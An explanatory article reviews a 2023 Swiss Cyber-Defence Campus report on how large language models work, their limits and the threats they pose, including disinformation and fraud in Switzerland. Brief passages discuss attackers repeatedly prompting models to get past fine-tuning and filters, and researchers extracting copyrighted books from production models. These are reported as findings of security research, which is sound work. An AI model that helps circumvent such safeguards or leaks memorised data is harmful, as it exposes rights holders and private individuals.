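# The Cyber-Defence Campus report on generative language models and cyber-defence (2023)

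## The report and its explanation of how language models work

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) is a 41-page public report by Andrei Kucharavy, Zachary Schillaci and seven colleagues on what large language models mean for cyber-defence, especially in Switzerland. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Kucharavy and colleagues posted the report on 21 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT and a week after it announced a stronger model, GPT-4. They had already written several pages of guesses about the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. When Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot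 ran on GPT-4, they kept those pages and added what little OpenAI had disclosed about the model.

The project was funded by the Cyber-Defence Campus, which is part of armasuisse, the Swiss federal office for defence procurement and technology. The Campus works with universities and companies on cyber-security research for the defence ministry. It also monitors new technologies so that the ministry learns early of the threats they may bring.

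Kucharavy, who led the writing, now teaches at HES-SO Valais-Wallis, a university of applied sciences, and has worked on generative AI and cyber-defence since 2020, according to the conference profile *Prof. Dr. Andrei Kucharavy* from Swiss Cyber Storm. His co-authors came from the Campus, HES-SO, the University of Lausanne, the technical university EPFL and the consultancy Effixis. The two from Effixis, chief executive Remi Sabonnadiere and head of AI Schillaci, declared a conflict of interest because their company sells AI consulting and training. They drafted the pages on business trends, which include a forecast that AI consultancies would find work adapting the models for other firms. Kucharavy drafted the technical explanation and the threat analysis, so the conflict has little bearing on the parts most relevant here.

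### From tokens to the Transformer

The report's explanation starts with tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes instead of letters or words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Each token has a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of very many dimensions, where tokens with similar meanings lie close together. A sentence is then a path through this space. In training, the model learns roughly how often similar paths occurred in the training text, so after "dog, cat, cow", likely next stops are "goat" and "sheep". This picture is a good one, provided the reader remembers that only the space is continuous. The tokens are separate items on a fixed list of tens of thousands, and at every step the model assigns a probability to each one.

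Early neural language models used a recurrent network, which handles one token at a time and feeds its own output back in along with the next token. Kucharavy and colleagues identify two faults in this design. The network cannot start on the tenth token before it has finished the ninth, so engineers could not spread the training over many processors. Information from the start of a text also had to pass through every later step, and tended to fade on the way.

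Attention addressed the second fault. In 2015 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, who worked on machine translation, added a network that rates how much each token matters for the next word. The Campus report says this network selects a smaller set of "important" tokens, which is misleading because the network weighs tokens by degree. It computes a score *s* for each token and turns the scores into weights with softmax, which divides exp(*s*) by the sum of exp(*s*) over all the tokens. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Since an exponential is never zero, every token the network considers keeps some weight. The distinction matters because the report itself later uses the term "soft attention" and attributes many of the models' failings to it.

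Two years later Ashish Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part and kept only the attention. Their design, the Transformer, can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, and developers can use as many processors as they can afford. Kucharavy and colleagues say the race for size began at this point. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Transformer was worth almost two years of progress in the field. The original version had an encoder to process a text and a decoder to produce the translation. OpenAI's GPT models use only the decoder. They can take into account only a limited stretch of text, called the context window, or "attention span" in the report. It was 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018 and 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020.

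During training, the model receives a passage and gives probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, or loss. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. In GPT-type models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real token. If that probability was 0.95, the loss is about 0.05; if it was 0.02, the loss is 3.9. Kucharavy and colleagues describe the loss as how near the predicted token comes to the real one, but predicting a token with a similar meaning does not by itself reduce the loss.

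The report also describes the trained model as "looking for" the most likely continuation in its training data. The model has only its parameters and cannot search that data. Its parameters can still hold whole passages well enough for the model to reproduce them, which is known as memorisation. The authors contrast this with generalisation, the ability to compose text that no one has written before.

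### Choosing the next token

A sampling strategy is the rule that picks one token from the model's list of probabilities. That token is added to the prompt (the text the model starts from) before the next prediction. The report describes four strategies and relies on *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019). Maximum likelihood always takes the most probable token. Beam search, which the report calls "beaming", looks several tokens ahead for the most probable chain. Both give much the same answer each time they are given the same prompt, which is a drawback if the user wants a story. Top-K draws at random from the K most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

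Suppose a model given the prompt "The capital of France is" assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and the next two most likely words 0.02 and 0.01. Top-K with K = 3 keeps all three and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, so it picks a word other than "Paris" about 3% of the time (0.03/0.98). Top-p at 0.9 keeps only "Paris", because its probability already exceeds 0.9. If the prompt is instead the opening of a fairy tale, and six continuations have a probability of 0.15 each, top-p at 0.9 keeps all six, because five add up to only 0.75 and six to 0.90. Top-K with K = 3 discards three of these equally good options. No single K suits both prompts, and Holtzman and colleagues gave this as their reason for letting the size of the set vary.

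Top-K sampling chooses among the K most likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Kucharavy and colleagues write only that the rule "randomly samples" one of the top K tokens, which a reader could take to mean that each is equally likely. That reader would expect a wrong capital two times out of three.

The report's account of what goes wrong without random sampling needs a larger correction, because the typical failure is repetition. The report says that a model that always takes the most likely token tends to reach a chain of words for which it knows no continuation, and then produces nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues tested the strategies by generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2, and the likelihood-maximising methods produced repetitive text. One sample repeats the name of a Mexican university many times. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes another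 repetition more likely.

The opposite method, drawing from the whole list of tokens, produced nonsense. The probabilities also come from a softmax, so even absurd continuations necessarily receive some probability, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains. In the example of the French capital, the tens of thousands of tokens outside the top three share a probability of 0.02. If the same were true at every step, the probability that a 200-token passage contained none of these tokens would be 0.98 to the power of 200, which is less than 2%. Top-K and top-p both exclude this tail of unlikely tokens.

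### From continuing text to answering questions

A model with no further training continues text, which is not always helpful. Kucharavy and colleagues give the example of a user who asks GPT-3 a multiple-choice question and gets more multiple-choice questions back, because such questions appear in collections in the training data. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. OpenAI did this in two rounds for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The first round used examples of how people respond to instructions. In the second, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, written "RFHF" in the report), workers ranked the model's answers, a separate model learned to predict their rankings, and its scores guided further training.

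The separate model, which researchers generally call a reward model, is used mainly in training, before the chatbot reaches users. The report calls it a "censor", although that name suggests a filter between the chatbot and its user. The report also describes two actual filters. "Critics" check the text as it is generated and can make the model try again, and the developer places hidden instructions before the user's prompt.

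OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice exam questions before and after fine-tuning with RLHF. The model did equally well on average, and OpenAI concluded that its exam results came mainly from the original training. This suggests that RLHF changed how the model responded far more than what it had learned.

### Data against size

Until 2022, the most reliable way to improve a language model was to make it larger. Developers went from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 within two years, and the loss fell predictably. Kucharavy and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had already used most of the publicly available text on the internet, and that a larger model would gain little without more text. They therefore expected improvement to come from larger datasets and better fine-tuning rather than larger models.

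They took the argument from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, to find out how best to spend a fixed budget of computation. They fitted the loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little training. Computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can shrink one penalty only by letting the other grow.

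In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised using most of any additional computation to train larger models. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the number of tokens should grow at the same rate. They attributed the disagreement largely to the fact that Kaplan's team had used one training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they were. To check their result, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

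The Campus report condenses this into a rule of about 10 tokens per parameter, but the right figure is about 20. The report's own table of chatbots shows this, as it lists a system built on Chinchilla with 1.4 trillion tokens and 70 billion parameters, a ratio of exactly 20. Hoffmann and colleagues give 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 3.7 trillion for one with 175 billion and 21.2 trillion for one with 1 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the original paper's confidence intervals but restates the principle of equal growth. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 as the rule of thumb.

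The error weakens the report's argument by understating how much more training data GPT-3 needed. The report puts it at over five times as much, but at 20 tokens per parameter it would have been nearly twelve times. The error also leads the report to list the open model GPT-NeoX among those that probably had enough training. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters and was trained on some 240 billion tokens, or 12 per parameter, which is too few by the 20-token standard.

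The authors used the rule to derive their own measure, the "compute-optimal normalized model size". It is the smaller of the model's actual size (N) and the largest size that its training data could support (D/10, or D/20 with the corrected ratio). The table gives this measure for three models, calculated from the sizes and token counts in Hoffmann and colleagues, alongside the scores they report on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects.

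| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Normalized size, ratio 10 | Normalized size, ratio 20 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 30 billion | 15 billion | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 30 billion | 15 billion | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 70 billion | 67.6% |

The measure ranks Chinchilla first, whereas parameter count alone would rank it last. But it rates GPT-3 and Gopher as equal, although their scores are 16 points apart. The authors conceded that differences in data quality and design may explain part of this gap. By the formula above, a larger model improves somewhat even when data is short, and more data helps even a model already trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The measure ignores both effects because it takes the minimum, which explains another part of the gap.

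Sources can also disagree on token counts. The report's table lists 2.81 trillion tokens for Google's chatbot model LaMDA, while Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion. At the report's ratio, LaMDA's normalized size is 137 billion parameters using the first count and 17 billion using the second. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agrees in *Scaling AI* that parameter counts are a poor way to compare models, and prefers the amount of computation used in training. That measure is simpler, but it cannot distinguish Gopher from Chinchilla, which were trained with the same amount of computation.

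The report was too pessimistic about predicting what larger models could do. It said that past a certain scale, models acquire new abilities, such as writing working programs, that no one had so far been able to anticipate. OpenAI had just reported a partial success in predicting this kind of ability. Its researchers used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, excluding the 15 hardest. The predictions were close except for the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. OpenAI added that some abilities remained hard to predict.

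### The size of GPT-4

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and nearly everything about its training, for competitive and safety reasons. Kucharavy and colleagues tried to estimate the size from a graph of loss against computation in OpenAI's technical report. They assumed that GPT-4 followed the scaling laws of Kaplan's team and that the loss on program code shown in the graph was comparable to loss on ordinary language. They calculated that GPT-4 would have about 17 trillion parameters and need some 28 trillion training tokens, 20 times the largest dataset that anyone had reported. They rejected the figure because they could not see where so much text would have come from.

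As an alternative, the report considered a mixture of experts. In a dense model, every parameter is used for every token. A mixture of experts contains many sub-networks, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* describes this design as now standard in frontier models. Such models scale differently from dense ones. The report cited Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion parameters and as few as 200 billion training tokens, and estimated about 2 trillion training tokens and a base model of around 1.1 trillion parameters for GPT-4.

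The report's conclusion was better than its reasoning. OpenAI had drawn the graph with GPT-4's computation set to 1, so it does not show absolute amounts, and code is generally more predictable than prose, which would make a model look larger than it is. The figure of 28 trillion tokens for 17 trillion parameters is also inconsistent with the report's own rule, by which such a model would have needed 170 trillion tokens. The 2 trillion tokens seem to come from applying the Switch Transformer's ratio to the same 17 trillion parameters, in which case the second estimate depends on the one the report had just rejected.

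The details about GPT-4 that have emerged since come from leaks. Within days, the news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters, but The Decoder pointed out that no other source had confirmed this. In July 2023, the analysts Patel and Wong published a much fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. According to The Decoder's summary (2023), it describes a mixture of 16 experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, two experts used at a time, and about 13 trillion training tokens. In March 2024, the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, referred in a speech to a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters, which many took to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024).

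If these figures are right, Kucharavy and colleagues were correct about the kind of model and came within a factor of two of its size, but underestimated its training data by a factor of six. The two active experts have about 220 billion parameters in total, not much more than all of GPT-3, so the main change from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in the parameters each token passes through was how much they had been trained. This fits the forecast by Kucharavy and colleagues well.

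Model sizes also changed after the 2023 report. In December 2024, Erdil observed in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading models had shrunk to about a tenth the size of GPT-4. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reported the underlying estimates as roughly 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

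The other half of the forecast, that usable text had nearly run out, was premature. In the same month as the report, OpenAI released a model whose reported training data was nine times the largest set known to the report's authors. Such totals may include repeated text, as Thompson (2023) cautions in *GPT-4* about his own, slightly higher estimate. The worry was common, and Digital Watch's *AI models are getting smaller and more powerful* mentions 2026 as a possible date for the exhaustion of high-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes small models that developers now deliberately train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. They could hardly have done this if the supply of text had been as close to running out as it looked in 2023.

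## The limits the report derives from next-token prediction

Kucharavy and colleagues list seven limits of generative language models. The models cannot be factual, will leak private information, have trouble with reasoning, have a short attention span, are limited to what was in their training data, can produce highly inappropriate text, and perpetuate bias. Each limit comes with a rule for users. The rule on facts is "No statement by Generative LLMs is to be trusted as factual without verification", and the one on privacy is "No non-public information should be provided to a Generative LLM during its training". The rule on reasoning is the strictest, because it rules out demanding tasks even if the user adds prompts, fine-tuning or tools. A year later, Kucharavy, Plancherel and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity*, repeated nearly the same list but softened this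 rule to say that users should not trust a model's reasoning "without verification".

One argument lies behind several of the limits, although the authors give it in pieces:

1. A model learns only how likely each continuation of a text is.
2. Soft attention weighs tokens by degrees and excludes none, so unwanted continuations keep a small probability above zero.
3. Fine-tuning and filters lower this probability but do not remove it.
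4. An attacker who keeps trying will find what remains.

The Cyber-Defence Campus report concludes that nobody can guarantee that a model will state only facts, keep its training data private or refuse a forbidden request. Even a rare failure becomes likely over enough tries. If each independent try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an unwanted answer, the probability of getting at least one in 10,000 tries is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. An attacker who gets only ten tries has about a 0.1% chance of success.

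### What prediction teaches a model

The Cyber-Defence Campus report infers that language models cannot represent logical connections, only which words tend to follow which, because they are trained to predict the next token. It describes a test of GPT-neo-2.7B, a small open model, which continued both "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not" with "Paris". This is good evidence that the model handled negation badly, but weak evidence about models trained this way in general.

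The next-token objective determines which predictions training rewards, but not how the model computes them. Suppose the training text contains sums. A model that has learned nothing about addition can only give each of the ten possible last digits a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. A model that works out the digit can give it a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. Storing the sums of all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers takes far more capacity than storing a procedure for adding, so training to predict text can favour learning to calculate.

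The premise also describes only the first stage of training. RLHF then rewards answers that people rate highly, so a chatbot's probabilities no longer simply reflect how often words follow each other in text. Likelihood and truth are also less separate than the argument assumes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that answers they give an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.

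### Why models state falsehoods

A better explanation of false statements comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their result does not depend on soft attention, on the Transformer or even on next-word prediction. They compare producing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. The test for the second task contains valid statements and plausible errors in equal parts, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

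err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model produces an error, err_iiv is its error rate in judging statements ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is usually small after the first stage of training.

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5, and δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often this model will name a wrong date. More generally, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong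 after the first stage of training.

A model can escape this bound by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to teach this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) criticises benchmarks for the same reason and names WildBench as the only one to give partial credit for uncertainty, though even there "I don't know" seems to score below a fair answer with minor errors. If this is right, developers could prevent many false statements by changing how they score models, without changing soft attention.

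A 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues seems to support the stronger word "cannot". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises it as showing that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof defines hallucination as any difference between the model's output and the correct output given by a computable function, so "I don't know" counts as hallucination wherever the function has an answer. It sets no minimum rate of hallucination, so a model that failed on one question in a billion would be consistent with it.

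### Where the remaining probability comes from

The small probabilities come from a separate softmax at the end of the network, not from soft attention. Recurrent language models without attention had one too. A model that completely ignored most earlier tokens would still give every token in its vocabulary some probability.

The sampling strategy can then reduce many of these probabilities to exactly zero, as top-K and top-p do. If a forbidden answer has to begin with a token that top-p excludes for a given prompt, no number of tries with that prompt will produce it. But an attacker can reword the prompt until the excluded token becomes likely, and Kucharavy and colleagues do describe unusual prompts that get around fine-tuning. Their claim is stronger in this form, but it depends on how many such prompts exist and how hard they are to find, which only experiments can settle. The 63% figure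 does not settle it either, since attackers learn from failed attempts and providers can block them.

The experiments so far support the report. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes extracting near-verbatim copies of two whole copyrighted books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced training text without a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning and trained filters generalise from examples, so they leave gaps. The report's premise is too broad only for filters that are ordinary software. A program that rejects every output containing a listed telephone number will always block that string of digits, although it will miss the number written out in words.

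### Guarantees from outside the model

Users should follow the rule on facts and check what matters, because a model's answers come with no guarantee. But the lack of a guarantee does not mean that models "cannot be factual". A model that made one mistake in 10,000 answers would also lack a guarantee, and most people would call it factual. How far to rely on a model depends on its error rate, the harm an error would do and the effort of checking.

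In mathematics, an outside check can supply the guarantee. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. An unreliable model may need more attempts to write a proof, but that doesn't affect whether an accepted proof is correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent results by AI agents that come with formal proofs. One is that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, which settles one of the Millennium Prize problems. The other is that a random grid at its critical density has no infinite connected cluster. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask, and most facts about the world, such as the opening hours of a polling station, have no comparable checker.

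Kucharavy and colleagues proposed addressing these limits within the model by using discrete layers, which would make yes-or-no decisions instead of graded ones. Such a layer could represent that a fact does or does not exist, or block slurs completely. But discrete layers are hard to train with the usual method, gradient descent, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if its input is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the input is −0.30. A small adjustment that moves the input to −0.29 leaves the output at 0 and the loss unchanged, so gradient descent provides no direction for the adjustment. Developers could instead try many variations and keep the best, as evolutionary algorithms do, but this is far less efficient. Kucharavy and colleagues speculated that Google had explored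 discrete layers and that OpenAI might be doing so, and were surprised that Google's paper on its PaLM model did not mention them.

The report overstated both the difficulty and the benefit of building firm yes-or-no decisions into a language model. The router in a mixture-of-experts model makes a discrete choice for every token, yet developers can train it by gradient descent because it also gives each chosen expert a weight, and the loss changes smoothly with that weight. Frontier models with this design still make factual errors. A layer that answers with a firm yes or no learns from the same data as the rest of the model, so it can also be wrong. It could enforce a ban on a particular word, but a few lines of ordinary code can do that too.

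### Reasoning

The report's arithmetic evidence comes from GPT-3, which could add and subtract two- or three-digit numbers but failed with longer ones. According to Kucharavy and colleagues, it did only slightly better than chance when multiplying two-digit numbers. They acknowledged that step-by-step prompts and calculators helped and that GPT-4 had improved significantly, but they still held that models have no reasoning abilities beyond what they have repeatedly encountered in training.

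That claim no longer holds. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported that the research-level problems among its 57 new ones were still "mostly unsolved". Twenty months later, Chandra and colleagues tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The answers were numbers that were hard to guess, and to the organisers' knowledge none was publicly available. Astra at first appeared to have failed several more problems, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions.

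One of the problems concerns black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime, but the closest published paper works in five dimensions. To solve it, an agent has to adapt the equations and then write a program that handles the points where they become singular. Astra got the problem right, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. The report's account predicts this kind of mistake, in which a model reproduces a familiar passage where it doesn't apply.

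The test has weaknesses. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, many problems were variations on recent papers, and some of the experts had used AI tools for their own solutions. Other work supports the result, however. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-graded the models' answers, found leading physics benchmarks close to saturation. The remaining difficulties are less like calculation. *PHYRD* (2026) attributes the remaining failures to theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are also poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. The 2023 rule is therefore obsolete for calculations with a checkable answer. The 2024 version, which only asks for verification, remains sensible, and the experts' solutions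 needed verification too.

### Long texts and new information

The report gives the models' attention span as 2,000 tokens, which was GPT-3's context window, and concludes that even the largest models could not answer questions that draw on several parts of a large document. This figure was already out of date, because GPT-4 had context windows of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. In February 2024, Google presented a version of Gemini that could process 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words.

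Agents can handle still more text by working in steps. In the physics test, Astra processed some 37 million tokens with web search on, or about 750,000 per problem. Roughly nine tenths of these were cached input, text the model had already processed at an earlier step, so the total reflects the length of the work more than the size of the window.

A model may not make good use of everything in a large window. The 2024 book cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that models concentrated on the beginning and end of long texts. Models also still fail at long tasks in other ways. In the physics test, GLM made a sign error early in a series of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Opus produced no valid answer to one problem because it repeatedly reached its output limit.

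A related limit is that models can draw only on their training data, so the report warns against using them for recent events, complex ideas and niche subjects. Yet the 46 physics problems that Astra solved without web search were extremely niche, and Chandra and colleagues believe that the leading models have memorised much of the research literature. Recent events, however, are something a model has to look up, and its answer then depends on the quality of the search and the pages it finds.

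### Factual errors

The report cites an average factual error rate of 20–30% for GPT-4. The figure comes from OpenAI's own tests, which used deliberately difficult questions, so it is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 was wrong in everyday use. No current test repeats those questions, but several measured how chatbots answered voters before the American elections of November 2026.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the largest analysis, which covered seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Over all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. When asked how to vote, ChatGPT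 gave a wrong or outdated answer about 10% of the time, Copilot about 25% and Claude about 33%. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit said that it got comparable results on the web.

Other tests found higher rates with different questions and standards. A study described in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) classed nearly a third of voting answers as incomplete or outdated. In the Washington Post, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) examined more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, covering every county in the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The errors often came from websites that were apparently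 also written with the help of AI.

Kucharavy and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that access to search moves the problem from recalling facts to writing good queries and summarising the results correctly. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that a test of Google's AI Overviews, commissioned by the New York Times, found that the cited sources did not support 37–56% of the answers, depending on the model. The test used general questions, and an unsupported answer may still be true, but a reader cannot confirm it from the citation. The contrast with physics fits the explanation by Kalai and colleagues, since an agent can calculate a physical quantity and test its program but cannot derive a particular county's registration deadline from a pattern.

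### Memorised text

The report's evidence that models leak private information comes from a 2021 paper by Carlini and colleagues, who recovered names, telephone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2. The model could also reproduce 834 digits of pi that appeared in only one training document. This disproved the earlier assumption that developers could avoid memorisation by training a model on each text as rarely as possible.

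The problem persists in larger and better-protected models. Researchers recovered *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both books probably appear in training data many times, so the result is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could recover a private document that appears once. However, *Extracting books from production language models* notes that extraction generally underestimates how much a model has memorised. The rule against training on non-public information is still sound for any model that outsiders can use.

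The report's explanation is less convincing. Kucharavy and colleagues doubted that developers could fully fix the leak in current models, because of soft attention. Yet in their forecasts they recommended differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training so that no one person's data can change the model much. In its simplest form, it limits how much more likely any output can become when one person's data is added. If the limit is a factor of 1.1, and a model trained without someone's telephone number would produce it by chance once in a million tries, a model trained with the number would produce it at most 1.1 times in a million. Developers can apply this method to a Transformer with ordinary soft attention. However, the noise makes learning less efficient, and Kucharavy and colleagues said it was still unclear how much less efficient it would be for language models.

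### Offensive text and bias

The Cyber-Defence Campus report claimed only that models can produce offensive text and that developers should filter what users see. Both points hold, since filters still miss other kinds of unwanted output.

Bias also persisted after the fine-tuning of 2023. The 2024 book illustrates gender bias with reference letters that Meta's chatbot LLaMA-2-70B-chat wrote for two fictional students, Joseph and Kelly. The election test by Innovating for the Public Good found unequal treatment by language. When asked in Spanish about voting, the services refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time, against 14% for the same questions in English. Gardner does not identify the cause, which could be the training data, the search results or the safeguards. The report's rule that a person should review a model's output before using it in a decision would help with a biased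 letter, but not with a missing answer.

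## The threats the report saw for Switzerland

Kucharavy and colleagues list nine threats: disinformation, leaks of private information, deeper indexing of the web, phishing, falsified records, locating soldiers through chat, help for unskilled attackers, insecure code suggestions and prompt injection. Most of these would worry any country, but they argue that Switzerland had more to lose than others because foreigners had found it unusually hard to deceive, and language models would remove that difficulty.

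### The language barrier

German-speaking Swiss use dialects that differ from Standard German and vary by region, and they also write in them in informal messages. In the French-speaking west, people dismissed scam emails in Standard German. Foreigners also misunderstood the country's institutions. Complaints about an incompetent president, for example, make little sense in Switzerland, where the post is largely ceremonial and rotates each year among the seven members of the government. A convincing operation therefore needed local recruits, who cost more than most operators could pay and might expose it.

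As evidence that this protection had gone, Kucharavy and colleagues stated that ChatGPT could understand and write Swiss German, even in reply to English prompts. They added that GPT-4 could reportedly imitate "minor Swiss dialects" such as Vallader, but gave no test results for either claim. Vallader is a variety of Romansh, a separate Romance language, so a model's skill in it is little evidence of skill in Swiss German.

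Later tests mostly measure transcription and translation, so they are only indirect evidence on the claim. In *SwissGPC v1.0* (2025), an automatic system transcribed 100 podcast samples into written Swiss German with a word error rate of 0.639, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference text. The paper attributes this mainly to the lack of a standard spelling. If a system spells two words of a five-word sentence differently from the reference text, it scores 0.4, even if any Swiss reader would understand the sentence. The lack of a standard may also help a forger, since readers expect spelling to vary.

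Swiss German speech is still difficult to transcribe. OpenAI's speech model Whisper had little Swiss German in its 680,000 hours of training audio and often produces approximate Standard German, stray English or invented text. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a word error rate of 25.6% for a fine-tuned version and cites rates of 12.1% to 17.5% from other teams. Developers also have material for training models to write dialect. *Can LLM Agents Identify Spoken Dialects like a Linguist?* (2026) describes a corpus with written versions of eight dialects, but with only one speaker for each.

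*Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter* (2025) tested translation systems and language models on six varieties of Romansh, including Vallader. The systems and models translated fairly well from Romansh into German but had trouble translating from German into Romansh, which is what a foreign forger would need. Developers are working on this weakness, and the training data for the open Swiss model described in *Apertus* (2025) includes word lists, translations and exercises in telling the Romansh varieties apart.

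For most fraud, however, dialect never mattered much. Swiss companies and authorities write to the public in Standard German, French or Italian, so a forger can imitate them without knowing dialect. Poor German held many fraudsters back. According to the Swiss cyber-security office (NCSC, or BACS in German), they usually relied on translations and copied templates, and sometimes mixed languages in one message. The NCSC's *Week 49* (2023) describes fraudsters turning to AI for correct templates, which Kucharavy's team had predicted nine months earlier.

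The language barrier lasted longer on the telephone. BACS's *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, still describes language as an obstacle for fraudulent callers and mentions a group that could speak only French. BACS expects AI interpreting tools to remove this obstacle too.

### Disinformation

Kucharavy and colleagues considered disinformation perhaps the most serious and immediate threat to Switzerland. Investigators had often exposed networks of fake accounts because the operators reused profile pictures or pasted the same text repeatedly. A language model can write new text for every message. If the operator fine-tunes it on Swiss texts and connects it to a database of each persona's biography, the model can play many fictional residents and keep each one's story consistent. The authors thought such accounts would be "essentially undetectable without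 additional tools".

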